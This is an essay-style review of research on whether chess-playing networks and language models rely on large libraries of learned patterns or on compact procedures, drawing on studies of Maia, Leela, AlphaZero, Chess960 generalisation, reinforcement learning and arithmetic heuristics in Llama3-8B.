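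How rare a pattern is depends on the amount of data. For *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected human chess games totaling 54 billion tokens, with four tokens per move. A pattern that occurs once in 100,000 positions would appear about 135,000 times in that collection, far more often than anyone could see it in a lifetime. Repeating a smaller collection would not have the same effect. In the version of the theory that *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses, further passes over the same data create no new rare skills.

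### Reasons to expect a library

Training a network to predict human moves rewards it for learning details specific to people, including their mistakes. A perfect chess program would always find the shorter win in Bilalić and colleagues' problem, so it would poorly predict the moves of the many players who found only the smothered mate. Even if a compact procedure for excellent chess existed, a network would still need to learn which familiar moves tempt players of each strength. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a related difference between two networks for the board game Othello. The network trained on random legal moves relied on the squares that made a move legal, while the one trained on championship games relied on much more of the board.

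A second argument is that a network that answers in a single pass can't keep following a line of play until the result becomes clear, as a search program can. Its input goes through a fixed series of layers, however hard the position is. An expert with only a second or two to choose has a similar problem and depends mainly on recognition. The resemblance is loose, however, because each layer does many calculations in parallel, so a network could in principle check dozens of short lines at once, which no person can do.

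A network also has plenty of room to store patterns. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess networks with 50 million parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 100 megabytes, about 300 times as much as a library of 50,000 chess chunks with one suggested move for each. So a network could store a large library even if it used its parameters inefficiently. This doesn't show that a network keeps such a library, since some networks first memorise their examples and later switch to a compact procedure.

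### The same predictions from different mechanisms

Two networks can produce the same output in different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares two networks that draw the same image, one produced by ordinary training and the other by an open-ended evolutionary search. The ordinarily trained network had a much messier internal organisation. But drawing a single image is an undemanding test, and there are fewer ways for a network to predict people's behaviour correctly in a great many new situations.

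A model can predict people's choices well and still work by a different mechanism than they do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training better than models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks, with an average loss of 0.44 compared with 0.56. The further training also made its internal activity match recordings of people's brains more closely, although it included no brain data.

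Accurate predictions like these may not mean that Centaur works the way people do. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this by changing the text of four experiments. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order always to choose option J, Centaur still predicted what the real participants had done better than the psychologists' models in all four tasks. When they left only the list of earlier choices, with no description of the task, it still did better in two. Liu and Ding suggest that Centaur exploits regularities in the answers, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices. Its predictions did get worse after these changes, so it had made some use of the missing text.

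The participants needed to know their task, but Centaur could often predict their choices without it. The claim that accurate prediction requires making the same distinctions as people do is therefore too strong, at least for simple experiments with few options. It may hold better for chess, where a player has many more options and the list of earlier moves fully determines the position.

Other critics object to treating prediction as explanation. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, point out that Centaur lacks basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that the same method would fit almost any data with regular patterns. For example, it could fit data from imaginary people whose memories became easier to recall over time, which serious theories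 of human memory rule out.

These objections count more against the claim that a network's library of patterns resembles an expert's than against the weaker claim that it has a large library, because the regularities Centaur uses are stored patterns too, even if people don't use them. Beckmann and Queloz also find that language models often apply several kinds of mechanism to one task at once, so finding one mechanism in a network doesn't exclude the others.

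### Networks that play better than their teachers

When a network learns from many people, some of their individual errors cancel out. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with games from the chess site Lichess. They trained each network only on games between players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500, using the games as text and leaving out the rules. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to establish its rating. The networks limited to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached about 1,500, well above all the players they had learned from, but the network limited to 1,500 did not surpass its players.

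The improvement depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a network plays a move other than the most probable one. At a temperature of 1, the network plays each move as often as it predicts people would. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that it then can't outperform its best teacher, if all the teachers face the same positions equally often. At a temperature near zero, it almost always plays the most probable move. Suppose each player finds the right move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise makes one of six mistakes, each with a probability of 10 per cent. Every player is usually wrong, but the right move is still the most common choice, so the network almost always plays it.

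For the network limited to 1,000, lowering the temperature to near zero raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per move, and by more than five in some positions. The method works only if different players make different mistakes. Players in the 1,500 group chose less varied moves in common positions, which may be why their network didn't improve.

Goldberg's formulas outperformed the psychologists they copied for a similar reason. In both cases the copy is more consistent than the original, but it need not work differently. Training still rewards a chess network for predicting human errors, and a low temperature only keeps it from playing them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues described the effect as removing errors, and wrote that it was not evidence that a network could find solutions beyond a human expert.

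*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two further ways for a network to surpass the experts it learns from. It can follow whoever knows the subject best, or combine facts that no single expert knew together. In one experiment, 100 simulated experts wrote about invented facts. Each expert got only 20 per cent of the facts right, but they made different mistakes, and the network trained on their writing learned more than 80 per cent.

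A network may therefore store more patterns than any of the people it learned from. But playing the most common move can also hide rare knowledge. If only one player in ten knows a certain sacrifice, the network will play what the other nine prefer, unless the earlier moves indicate an unusually strong player.

### Thinking that leaves no record

A game record includes the move a master chose but not the 50 or 60 positions the master may have examined first. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes human writing in general as a compressed version of the thinking behind it. A network that must predict the result in one pass can't copy this thinking, because it is missing from the data. The network may have to link the position directly to the move, even though the player had no such link. In such cases it would need more patterns than the expert, because it would have to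 recognise what the expert worked out. The difference should be smaller for fast games, such as those in Shen and colleagues' collection, where players had little time to calculate.

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Each new token requires another pass through all the layers, and each pass can use everything written so far. An answer of several thousand tokens therefore involves far more steps than a single pass, so it is no longer comparable to an expert's glance. A model can carry out a procedure such as look-ahead search in writing. But each token still comes from one pass, so each step may come from stored patterns, as do the moves a chess player considers during a search.

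### Rewarding success instead of resemblance

In reinforcement learning, a network tries a task, and the training program makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward, so the network no longer has to imitate people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a language model that learned to solve mathematical problems this way. Its rewards depended on the final answer and a required format, not on the reasoning. The researchers left out demonstrations of human reasoning because these might keep the model from finding better methods. The model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its written reasoning grew much longer.

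For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training program compared each answer's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If four of the 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't differ, so the model has nothing to learn from. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and DeepSeek started from one that had learned to predict text.

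Shen and colleagues used chess to separate what a network learns from people from what reinforcement learning adds. They trained networks in three stages:

1. The networks learned to predict moves in human games.
2. They learned to write out several possible continuations, arranged as a tree, before choosing a move. Another network that had learned from human games supplied these continuations.
3. They practised on puzzles and received a reward only if every move of the solution was right.

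On easy puzzles, the third stage mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the network's top three. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Shen and colleagues describe the raised moves as "nearly absent" beforehand, which somewhat overstates their rarity, because with 32 legal moves the average probability is about 3 per cent. After this stage, the networks considered more alternatives but looked hardly any further ahead, and they still did poorly on continuations of more than five moves.

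The better a network had predicted human moves, the more puzzles it solved after reinforcement learning. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.93 for short training and 0.99 for long training. This suggests that the human patterns remained important, although whatever makes a network better at prediction may also help it in other ways. By contrast, *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports that general language models with little chess knowledge soon stopped improving when they practised on chess puzzles, even after studying a thousand examples of good reasoning.

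A similar result comes from mathematics. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a small language model before and after reinforcement learning, which had raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The two versions preferred different tokens at only about 4 per cent of positions. When the researchers had the original version write the answers but substituted the newer version's choices at those positions, the score rose to 18.4 per cent. Just making the original version begin with "Alright" raised its score from 10.0 to 13.2 per cent.

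So the original version could write about 96 per cent of a much better answer. But a few tokens can change the course of an argument, as one move can in chess, and the answers with substitutions were nearly twice as long. Studies of the networks' internal activity also find limited change. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning largely preserves the original model's internal features, while further training on demonstrations creates specialised new ones. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning mostly refines existing patterns of reasoning and makes models better at chaining them together.

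This evidence suggests that a large store of patterns learned from people usually survives reinforcement learning, but the model uses it differently. The human contribution may shrink as training budgets grow. Shen and colleagues calculate that the best share of computing to devote to reinforcement learning rises from about 20 per cent for a network with 50 million parameters to 28 per cent for one with 680 million.

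### Predictions for three kinds of chess network

Researchers can train a chess network without any human moves. The network can learn to predict evaluations from an engine, a chess program that searches a very large number of positions, or it can learn from games against itself (self-play), as DeepMind's AlphaZero did. If networks take over their teachers' way of working, these networks should work differently from those trained on human games. Two rival views hold that the source of the data matters less, either because chess itself requires many patterns or because training tends to find general methods.

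| View | Trained on human moves | Trained on engine evaluations | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks take over the teacher's way of working | A library of human patterns, including common mistakes | Some form of search, because the engine searches | No particular reason to expect human patterns |
| Chess requires a large library | A large library, with human mistakes | A large library, including patterns unknown to people | A large library that overlaps with the human one where human patterns are good |
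| Training finds compact procedures | A general method, adjusted for human mistakes | A general method that also works in unfamiliar positions | A general method that also works in unfamiliar positions |

If a network trained on human moves had a large library of patterns, that would fit either of the first two views, so it would not show that the library came from the teachers. A network trained on an engine's evaluations provides a better test, because the engine gets its answers by search. If that network relies on stored patterns, it can't have copied that method from its teacher. The more likely causes would be the game and the limited number of steps in a single pass through the network.

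Testing a network on unfamiliar positions can help show whether it relies on learned patterns or a general method. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row, which makes memorised openings useless, and a network that depends on familiar arrangements should lose more strength than one with a general method. But many small patterns still occur in Chess960 games, and a few occur even on random boards, so a network could play Chess960 fairly well and still depend on learned patterns.

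## What networks trained on chess have learned

Researchers have trained chess networks on human moves, engine evaluations and games the networks played against themselves. They have studied what the networks learned by testing them on positions unlike those in their training, and by changing numbers inside a network to see how this affects its output.

### Networks trained on human moves

In 2020 Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, a set of networks that predict which move a person will play. Each network learned from players in one range of ratings, so it also learned their typical mistakes. Maia-2 (2024) replaced the set with a single network that takes the players' ratings as input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier networks on 884,049 positions from blitz games on Lichess. The test leaves out the first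 ten moves of each game, because a network could memorise them. It also leaves out everything after a player's clock first fell below 30 seconds.

| Network | Parameters | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

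A rate of 57 per cent may be closer to the maximum than it sounds. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that the same amateur may choose different moves in the same position, so no network could predict them all. Strong players seem more predictable. *Matilda* (2026) reports a test on slower games in which Maia-3 predicted 52 per cent of the moves of players rated 900 to 1,200 and 61 per cent for those rated 2,500 to 2,800. Maia-2 predicted between 48 and 52 per cent at every level.

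Networks also predict human moves better when they are given the earlier moves. Maia-3 receives the previous seven positions along with the current one, and its predictions were substantially worse without them. *Otter* (2026) describes a network that uses the history of the game and the time on the clock. On a different set of games, it correctly predicted 55.2 per cent of moves, compared with 47.6 per cent for a version given only the position. The best move rarely depends on how a position arose, so the history probably helps because it reveals something about the player, such as a plan already under way.

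Monroe and colleagues also looked for patterns inside Maia-3. They trained a second network to describe Maia-3's internal activity as a combination of 8,192 features, then looked at the positions where each feature was most active. Many features matched familiar tactics such as forks and pins, and were most active on the squares involved. This is some evidence that Maia-3 has a library of patterns, but a feature that marks a fork could also be one step in a calculation. The researchers chose the number of features, so it doesn't show how many patterns Maia-3 has stored.

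### A network trained on an engine's evaluations

The best-known network that plays well without search learned from Stockfish 16, an engine that does search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took about 530 million positions from ten million human games. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after it. The network learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates and was not trained on the moves that people had played.

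The network scores each legal move separately and plays the one with the highest score. The largest version has 270 million parameters. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. Its rating was only 2,299 when it played mostly against other programs. Strong players who studied its games found that it usually lost to programs through a single tactical mistake. A person who recognised good moves but never checked them might lose in the same way.

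In completely won positions, the network could switch between winning plans without finishing any of them, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all five were almost certain to win.

Only 14.7 per cent of the positions in a set of new games, and 1.3 per cent of the puzzles, had appeared in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network can't have memorised its answers, and that it has learned an approximation of Stockfish's search. They are right that it can't have memorised every whole position, but a store of smaller patterns would also work on new boards.

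Tests with smaller networks suggest that several steps of processing are useful. With the number of parameters held constant, a network with two layers solved 55 per cent of puzzles, one with eight layers solved 80 per cent and one with 16 layers solved 81 per cent. However, four layers did worse than two, and 32 did no better than 16. The extra layers could be doing a kind of look-ahead, or they could be combining small patterns into larger ones.

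### Networks trained by self-play

AlphaZero started from the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source re-creation. Each system's network outputs a probability for every legal move and a prediction of the game's result. A search program uses both to explore possible lines of play. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search preferred and how the game ended.

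Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included these networks with and without their search programs. Without search, a network can either play the move it rates most probable or predict the result after each legal move and play the one with the best predicted result.

| System | Most probable move | Best predicted result after one move | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
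| Leela | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Network trained on Stockfish's evaluations | – | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds for each legal move | – | – | 2,711 |

Adding search raises Leela's strength by 566 rating points over playing the network's most probable move, and AlphaZero's by 693, so neither network has learned everything that search can work out. But Leela without search is about as strong as the network that learned from Stockfish. Strong play without search therefore doesn't require training on human moves or on an outside engine. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in size, training data and inputs.

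### Rules and judgement in unfamiliar positions

In October 2025 two groups tested 270-million-parameter networks on positions that no standard game would contain. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained their own network on about 525 million of the positions Ruoss and colleagues had collected. The network learned only which move Stockfish rated best, not how good each move was. Before training, they removed every position where a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions made up less than half a per cent of the data.

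They then tested the network on the kinds of positions they had removed, on Chess960 starting positions, and on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights and four rooks. This network could make illegal moves, unlike Ruoss and colleagues' network, which could choose only among legal ones.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
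| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's knowledge of how the pieces move carried over to boards it had never seen. All four of its illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles involved a pinned piece, and it handled the other 338 positions with a pinned piece correctly. This looks more like a compact procedure than a memorized list of boards, which would be little help in a position with 15 knights.

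The network's ability to choose good moves carried over less well to Chess960. Several moves are often equally good at the start of a game, which makes matching Stockfish's choice a harsh test and partly explains the low figure. But the network also advanced the queen's pawn or the c-pawn beside it two squares in 695 of the 959 starting positions (72 per cent). Stockfish chose one of these moves in 267 (28 per cent) and otherwise varied its choice with the arrangement of the pieces. Both moves are standard openings in ordinary chess, and the network seems to have kept playing them when the reasons for them no longer applied.

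Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play 500 games each of standard chess and Chess960 against Stockfish at its five lowest levels, which deliberately make errors. In the Chess960 games, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides, so the network did not have to find its own opening. The network scored 61 per cent in standard chess and 36 per cent in Chess960. Its rating relative to the other players fell from 88 to −110, and it dropped from third place out of six to fifth.

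The network also played Horde, a stranger variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. It made legal moves 96 per cent of the time but finished last, winning 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. Perhaps it did better as Black because capturing pieces is usually a good idea in ordinary chess too.

On Lichess, the network was rated 1,550 in very fast standard games and 1,571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that it plays the two almost equally well against the site's users.

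### Human concepts in Chess960

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They studied the network of Ruoss and colleagues with probes rather than by having it play. Probes are small programs that learn to detect a particular piece of information in a network's internal activity. If a probe can determine from that activity whether a position contains a knight outpost (a secure square deep in the opponent's territory), the network holds information related to that concept.

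The standard positions for six concepts came from a published test suite of 1,500 positions. For Chess960, players rated above 2,200 labelled 240 positions from high-level games, 40 for each concept. The table gives the accuracy of the best of the three types of probe, trained on standard positions.

| Concept | Tested on standard chess | Tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
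| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe a drop of 10 to 20 per cent and argue that the network depends on memorised patterns instead of understanding concepts. But the drops in this table range from 4 to 11 percentage points and average 8. Across all three types of probe, the largest drop is under 12 points.

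It is also unclear whether the network or the probe failed. A probe trained on standard positions may detect something that usually accompanies an outpost in standard games, and then fail in Chess960 even if the network represents outposts just as well there. Probes trained on Chess960 positions should have avoided this problem, but they were even less accurate for several concepts. Lomasov and colleagues think Chess960 positions are harder for the network to interpret. Another possible reason is that these probes were trained on only 240 positions.

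The concepts were easiest to detect near the start of the network. Accuracy was mostly between 70 and 85 per cent in the early layers but 50 to 65 per cent by the fifteenth. Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a shift from human to "alien" representations. A simpler explanation is that the last layers keep only the information used to rate the move. The network's output doesn't include whether there is an outpost, so the network can discard that information once it has affected the rating.

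### Why the two studies seem to disagree

One study found that a network plays Chess960 almost as well as standard chess, while the other found a weakness that it attributes to memorisation. The networks are probably too similar to explain much of this difference. Both have 270 million parameters, a similar design and training positions from the same collection, although one learned Stockfish's best moves and the other learned its evaluations of every move.

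The difference in opponents matters more. In standard chess on Lichess, Mészáros and colleagues' network faced opponents with an average rating of 1,572, and only 14 per cent of its games were against people. In Chess960 the average was 2,041, and 57 per cent were against people. The network scored 44.5 per cent in standard games and 30 per cent in Chess960. Applying the Elo formula to these averages gives a performance of about 1,530 in standard chess and 1,890 in Chess960, but it is hard to believe that the network is far better at the unfamiliar game. The Chess960 average probably combines weak opponents it beat with very strong ones it had no chance against. The network's two Lichess ratings also come from separate pools of players, so their similarity is poor evidence of equal skill.

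The games against Stockfish are a better test because the network faced the same programs in both variants, and it clearly played worse in Chess960. Ruoss and colleagues found a larger drop with their smallest network, which has nine million parameters. Its Lichess rating, earned mainly against programs, was 2,054 in standard chess but 1,539 in Chess960. Lomasov and colleagues refer to a collapse in the 270-million-parameter network's Chess960 play, but Ruoss and colleagues tested only the small network in that variant.

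The two studies also measure different things. After the change, the rate of legal moves barely falls, concept probes lose about a tenth of their accuracy, and play against engines gets much worse. A network that combined general rules of movement with a library of learned judgements would produce this pattern. A fully general method of choosing moves should have lost little strength, because Chess960 changes only the starting position and some details of castling. But the network still finished above the weakest level of Stockfish in the Chess960 tournament, so some of what it had learned was still useful.

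### How people fare in Chess960

People also lose their memorised openings in Chess960. The game has 960 starting positions, according to ChessBase's *Quantifying complexity in Chess960*. Bobby Fischer proposed it in 1996 because he thought players were preparing their openings too much. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* found that masters normally follow known openings for about 18 half-moves. Nobody can prepare to that depth for 960 starting positions.

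The strongest players are still the strongest in Chess960. The former world champion Magnus Carlsen won all nine games in the Grenke Open, a large Chess960 tournament. But a ranking can stay the same while everyone plays worse, as in blitz. TheArticle's *Heresy on the chessboard*, a hostile opinion piece, argues that Carlsen's performance rating there can't fairly be compared with ratings from standard chess. It is right on this point, because none of the players could use their opening preparation. Starting positions also vary in difficulty, as Marc Barthelemy argues in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025).

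Bilalić and colleagues' study of opening specialists gives a better estimate of what people lose outside their speciality. The specialists recalled positions from other openings less well, by the equivalent of about 200 Elo points. *No level up!*, a paper on expertise in video games, reviews similar research in medicine, political science and the design of experiments. Experts outside their speciality fall back on general methods and perform less well, but they keep part of their advantage.

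The network's rating relative to Stockfish also fell by about 200 points in Chess960. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because one figure measures memory for unfamiliar openings and the other measures whole games from shuffled positions. Still, a fall of this size is no reason to think that the network depends on familiar patterns more than people do. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the network held up better on Lichess because its human opponents also lacked their usual patterns, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. Testing this would require people of known strength to play the network at both variants.

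### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so its network can help separate the effect of those games from the effect of chess itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, used probes to look for human chess concepts at different stages of the network's training. The probes could accurately predict many of these concepts from the network's internal activity, although nothing in its training rewarded playing or thinking like a person. The network's knowledge of openings developed quickly around the time many of these concepts appeared.

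Some human concepts are therefore useful enough that a network will develop something similar without human examples. If a network trained on human games represents forks and pins, it may have learned them from the game itself rather than from the human players.

AlphaZero also learned patterns that go beyond human ones. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its internal activity for concepts that were common in its own games but not in human ones. They kept only those they could teach to another network, and turned them into puzzles for four leading grandmasters to study. Their method treats each concept as a single direction in the network's activity, so it would miss any that the network represents in a more complicated way.

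### Look-ahead inside Leela

A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, went further by changing Leela's internal activity. They studied the network without its search program, so any look-ahead had to happen within a single pass through its 15 layers. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, so they could change the numbers for one square at a time.

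They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not, because these were more likely to require look-ahead. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The experiment then had four steps:

1. Make a small change to the board that spoils the solution but hardly affects the weaker network's output.
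2. Run Leela on the original board and on the changed one.
3. Run it again on the original, but replace the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the changed board.
4. Measure how far the probability of the correct first move falls.

In the middle layers, the target square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) was unusually important, although no piece had moved there yet. On average, replacing that square's numbers in the tenth layer had an effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50 to 13 per cent. Excluding the target of the first move and the square the researchers had changed, the most influential other square had an effect equivalent to a smaller drop, from 50 to 37 per cent.

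They also found a component in the twelfth layer that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first one. Cutting that connection, one of about 1.5 million, greatly reduced the probability of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the player's next move with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network, which shows that the probe was not working out the answer by itself.

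This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. But Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles that Leela had solved, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. The opponent captured on the square where the first move landed in 83 per cent of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, and the effects were weaker in the rest of the chosen puzzles. The researchers also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several.

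*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer puzzles and alternative lines. The fifth half-move had clear effects in many positions, and the seventh had detectable but much weaker ones. For comparison, Gobet's Swiss masters looked five half-moves ahead on average. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares of one line often made Leela switch to the other, so it seems to consider more than one line.

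Cruz also found that the mechanism depends on the type of position. The connection Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. Other components mattered more when all three moves went to the same square, and no single component stood out when the opponent replied elsewhere. A programmer's search routine would treat all these cases alike, but Leela seems to have learned several partly separate kinds of look-ahead, each suited to a familiar type of exchange. Its method therefore seems to be something between a compact procedure and a library of patterns.

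### When habit overrides look-ahead

Leela sometimes finds the right move in its middle layers and then plays another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move it would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In one puzzle, it would have chosen captures after the early layers, a check after the ninth and a quiet rook move after the twelfth, but its final output was the winning knight sacrifice. Playing strength rose from 351 at the input to 2,268 at the end, with much of the gain in the last few layers.

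In other puzzles, the solution appeared in a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, about a quarter of which were checkmates in two moves. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests, they still found signs of look-ahead. In 97 per cent of cases, Leela's prediction of the game's result also favoured the correct move over the one it chose.

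The correct move was usually a check or a capture, and 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, but Leela mostly replaced the correct move with a quiet one. The last layers put more weight on safety, such as protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. To test whether this caused the mistakes, Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activity near the end of the network to put less weight on the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had missed before the change and missed 129 that it had solved.

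Caution usually works in normal games, and positions where a sacrifice wins are rare, so training may never have corrected Leela's preference for cautious moves. The training target did not cause this preference, because the search used in Leela's training would have put 93 per cent of its weight on the correct move in these puzzles.

The result resembles the Einstellung effect, but Leela had represented the better move before choosing another, while the chess players who showed the effect apparently never found the shorter win. A network that misses a checkmate in two may still have looked ahead, so it is risky to infer a network's method from its mistakes.

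### Whether human games make a difference

Networks trained on human moves clearly differ from self-play networks in what they predict, since Maia reproduces human mistakes and benefits from clues about a player's plans. How they differ internally is less clear. Both kinds contain recognisable chess concepts, and AlphaZero also has some that are rare in human games. Leela's excessive caution shows that a network can learn misleading habits without human examples.

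Leela was trained on the moves a search preferred, but not on the lines behind them, so it had to develop its own way of looking ahead. Its look-ahead therefore doesn't show that a network copies the method that produced its training data. A network trained on human moves might also learn to look ahead in its own way, since people calculate before they choose.

None of these studies ran the look-ahead tests on Maia, and none of the Chess960 tests included Maia or Leela. Comparing Maia with Leela would be fairly easy, because Monroe and colleagues used the same design for Maia-3 and a recent Leela network. Both networks process the board square by square, so the method of Jenner and colleagues should work on either. Their shared design also means that any difference in the results would be more likely to come from the training data.

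## What networks do when a short algorithm exists

A chess network may have to rely on stored patterns, since nobody knows a short procedure for strong play that runs fast enough. But children learn a short procedure for adding whole numbers of any length, and the text that language models learn from describes it many times. If a language model still adds by combining stored patterns, the lack of a short procedure can't be the only reason networks store them.

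A language model could also memorise the answers. If both numbers are between 0 and 300, there are 301 × 301 = 90,601 sums. At ten bits per answer, a complete table would take about 0.11 megabytes. A model with eight billion parameters has room for more than 100,000 such tables.

### Heuristic neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the method four language models use to do arithmetic, concentrating on Meta's Llama3-8B. They gave the model short problems such as "226 − 68 =" to answer without writing any working. To find the components responsible, they used the same kind of replacement test as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela, replacing each component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. They then kept the components with the largest effects, set all the others to their average activity, and checked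 whether the model still favoured the right answers.

The remaining components, called a circuit, preserved 96 per cent of the full model's performance, measured by the score it gave the right answer. They included a few attention heads, which copy information between token positions. Addition, subtraction and division needed six heads each, and multiplication needed 20. These heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where neurons in the second half of the model produce the answer.

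Each neuron in these layers is active for certain inputs and, when active, raises or lowers the scores of possible next tokens. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for the model to answer correctly, a total of 3,200 for each operation. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each neuron was active and found five types.

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
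| Range | A number lies in a certain interval | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number leaves a certain remainder | The result is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | A number has certain digits in certain places | The result has a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same | In subtraction, the neuron raises the score of 0 |
| Several results | A division has one of a few unrelated answers | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

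The score of each possible answer is a sum over the neurons:

score(158) = *a*₁*w*₁(158) + *a*₂*w*₂(158) + …

Here *a* is how active a neuron is on this problem and *w*(158) is how much it supports the answer 158. Suppose one neuron supports every number from 150 to 180, another every number that ends in 8, and a third every number with a 5 in the tens place. All three support 158 and no other number, although 20 other numbers below 1,000 are supported by two.

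The probability of an answer is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. If each neuron adds 2 to the scores of the numbers it supports, 158 is the most likely answer, but its probability is only 11 per cent because many other numbers also receive support. If five such neurons detect each pattern, so that each pattern adds 10, the probability rises to 99.9 per cent. This example is simplified, but it shows that many imprecise cues can add up to an exact answer.

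Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, meaning a system that combines many heuristics to produce its output, with no single general algorithm. To test this, they switched off all the neurons of one kind, such as those that detect an even first number. Accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the heuristic, and by less on other problems. In a second test, they switched off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem. In one model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

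The method also makes mistakes, as one would expect of heuristics. Llama3-8B answered 97 per cent of additions correctly but only 84 per cent of multiplications. When it was wrong, it still had relevant neurons, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker on average.

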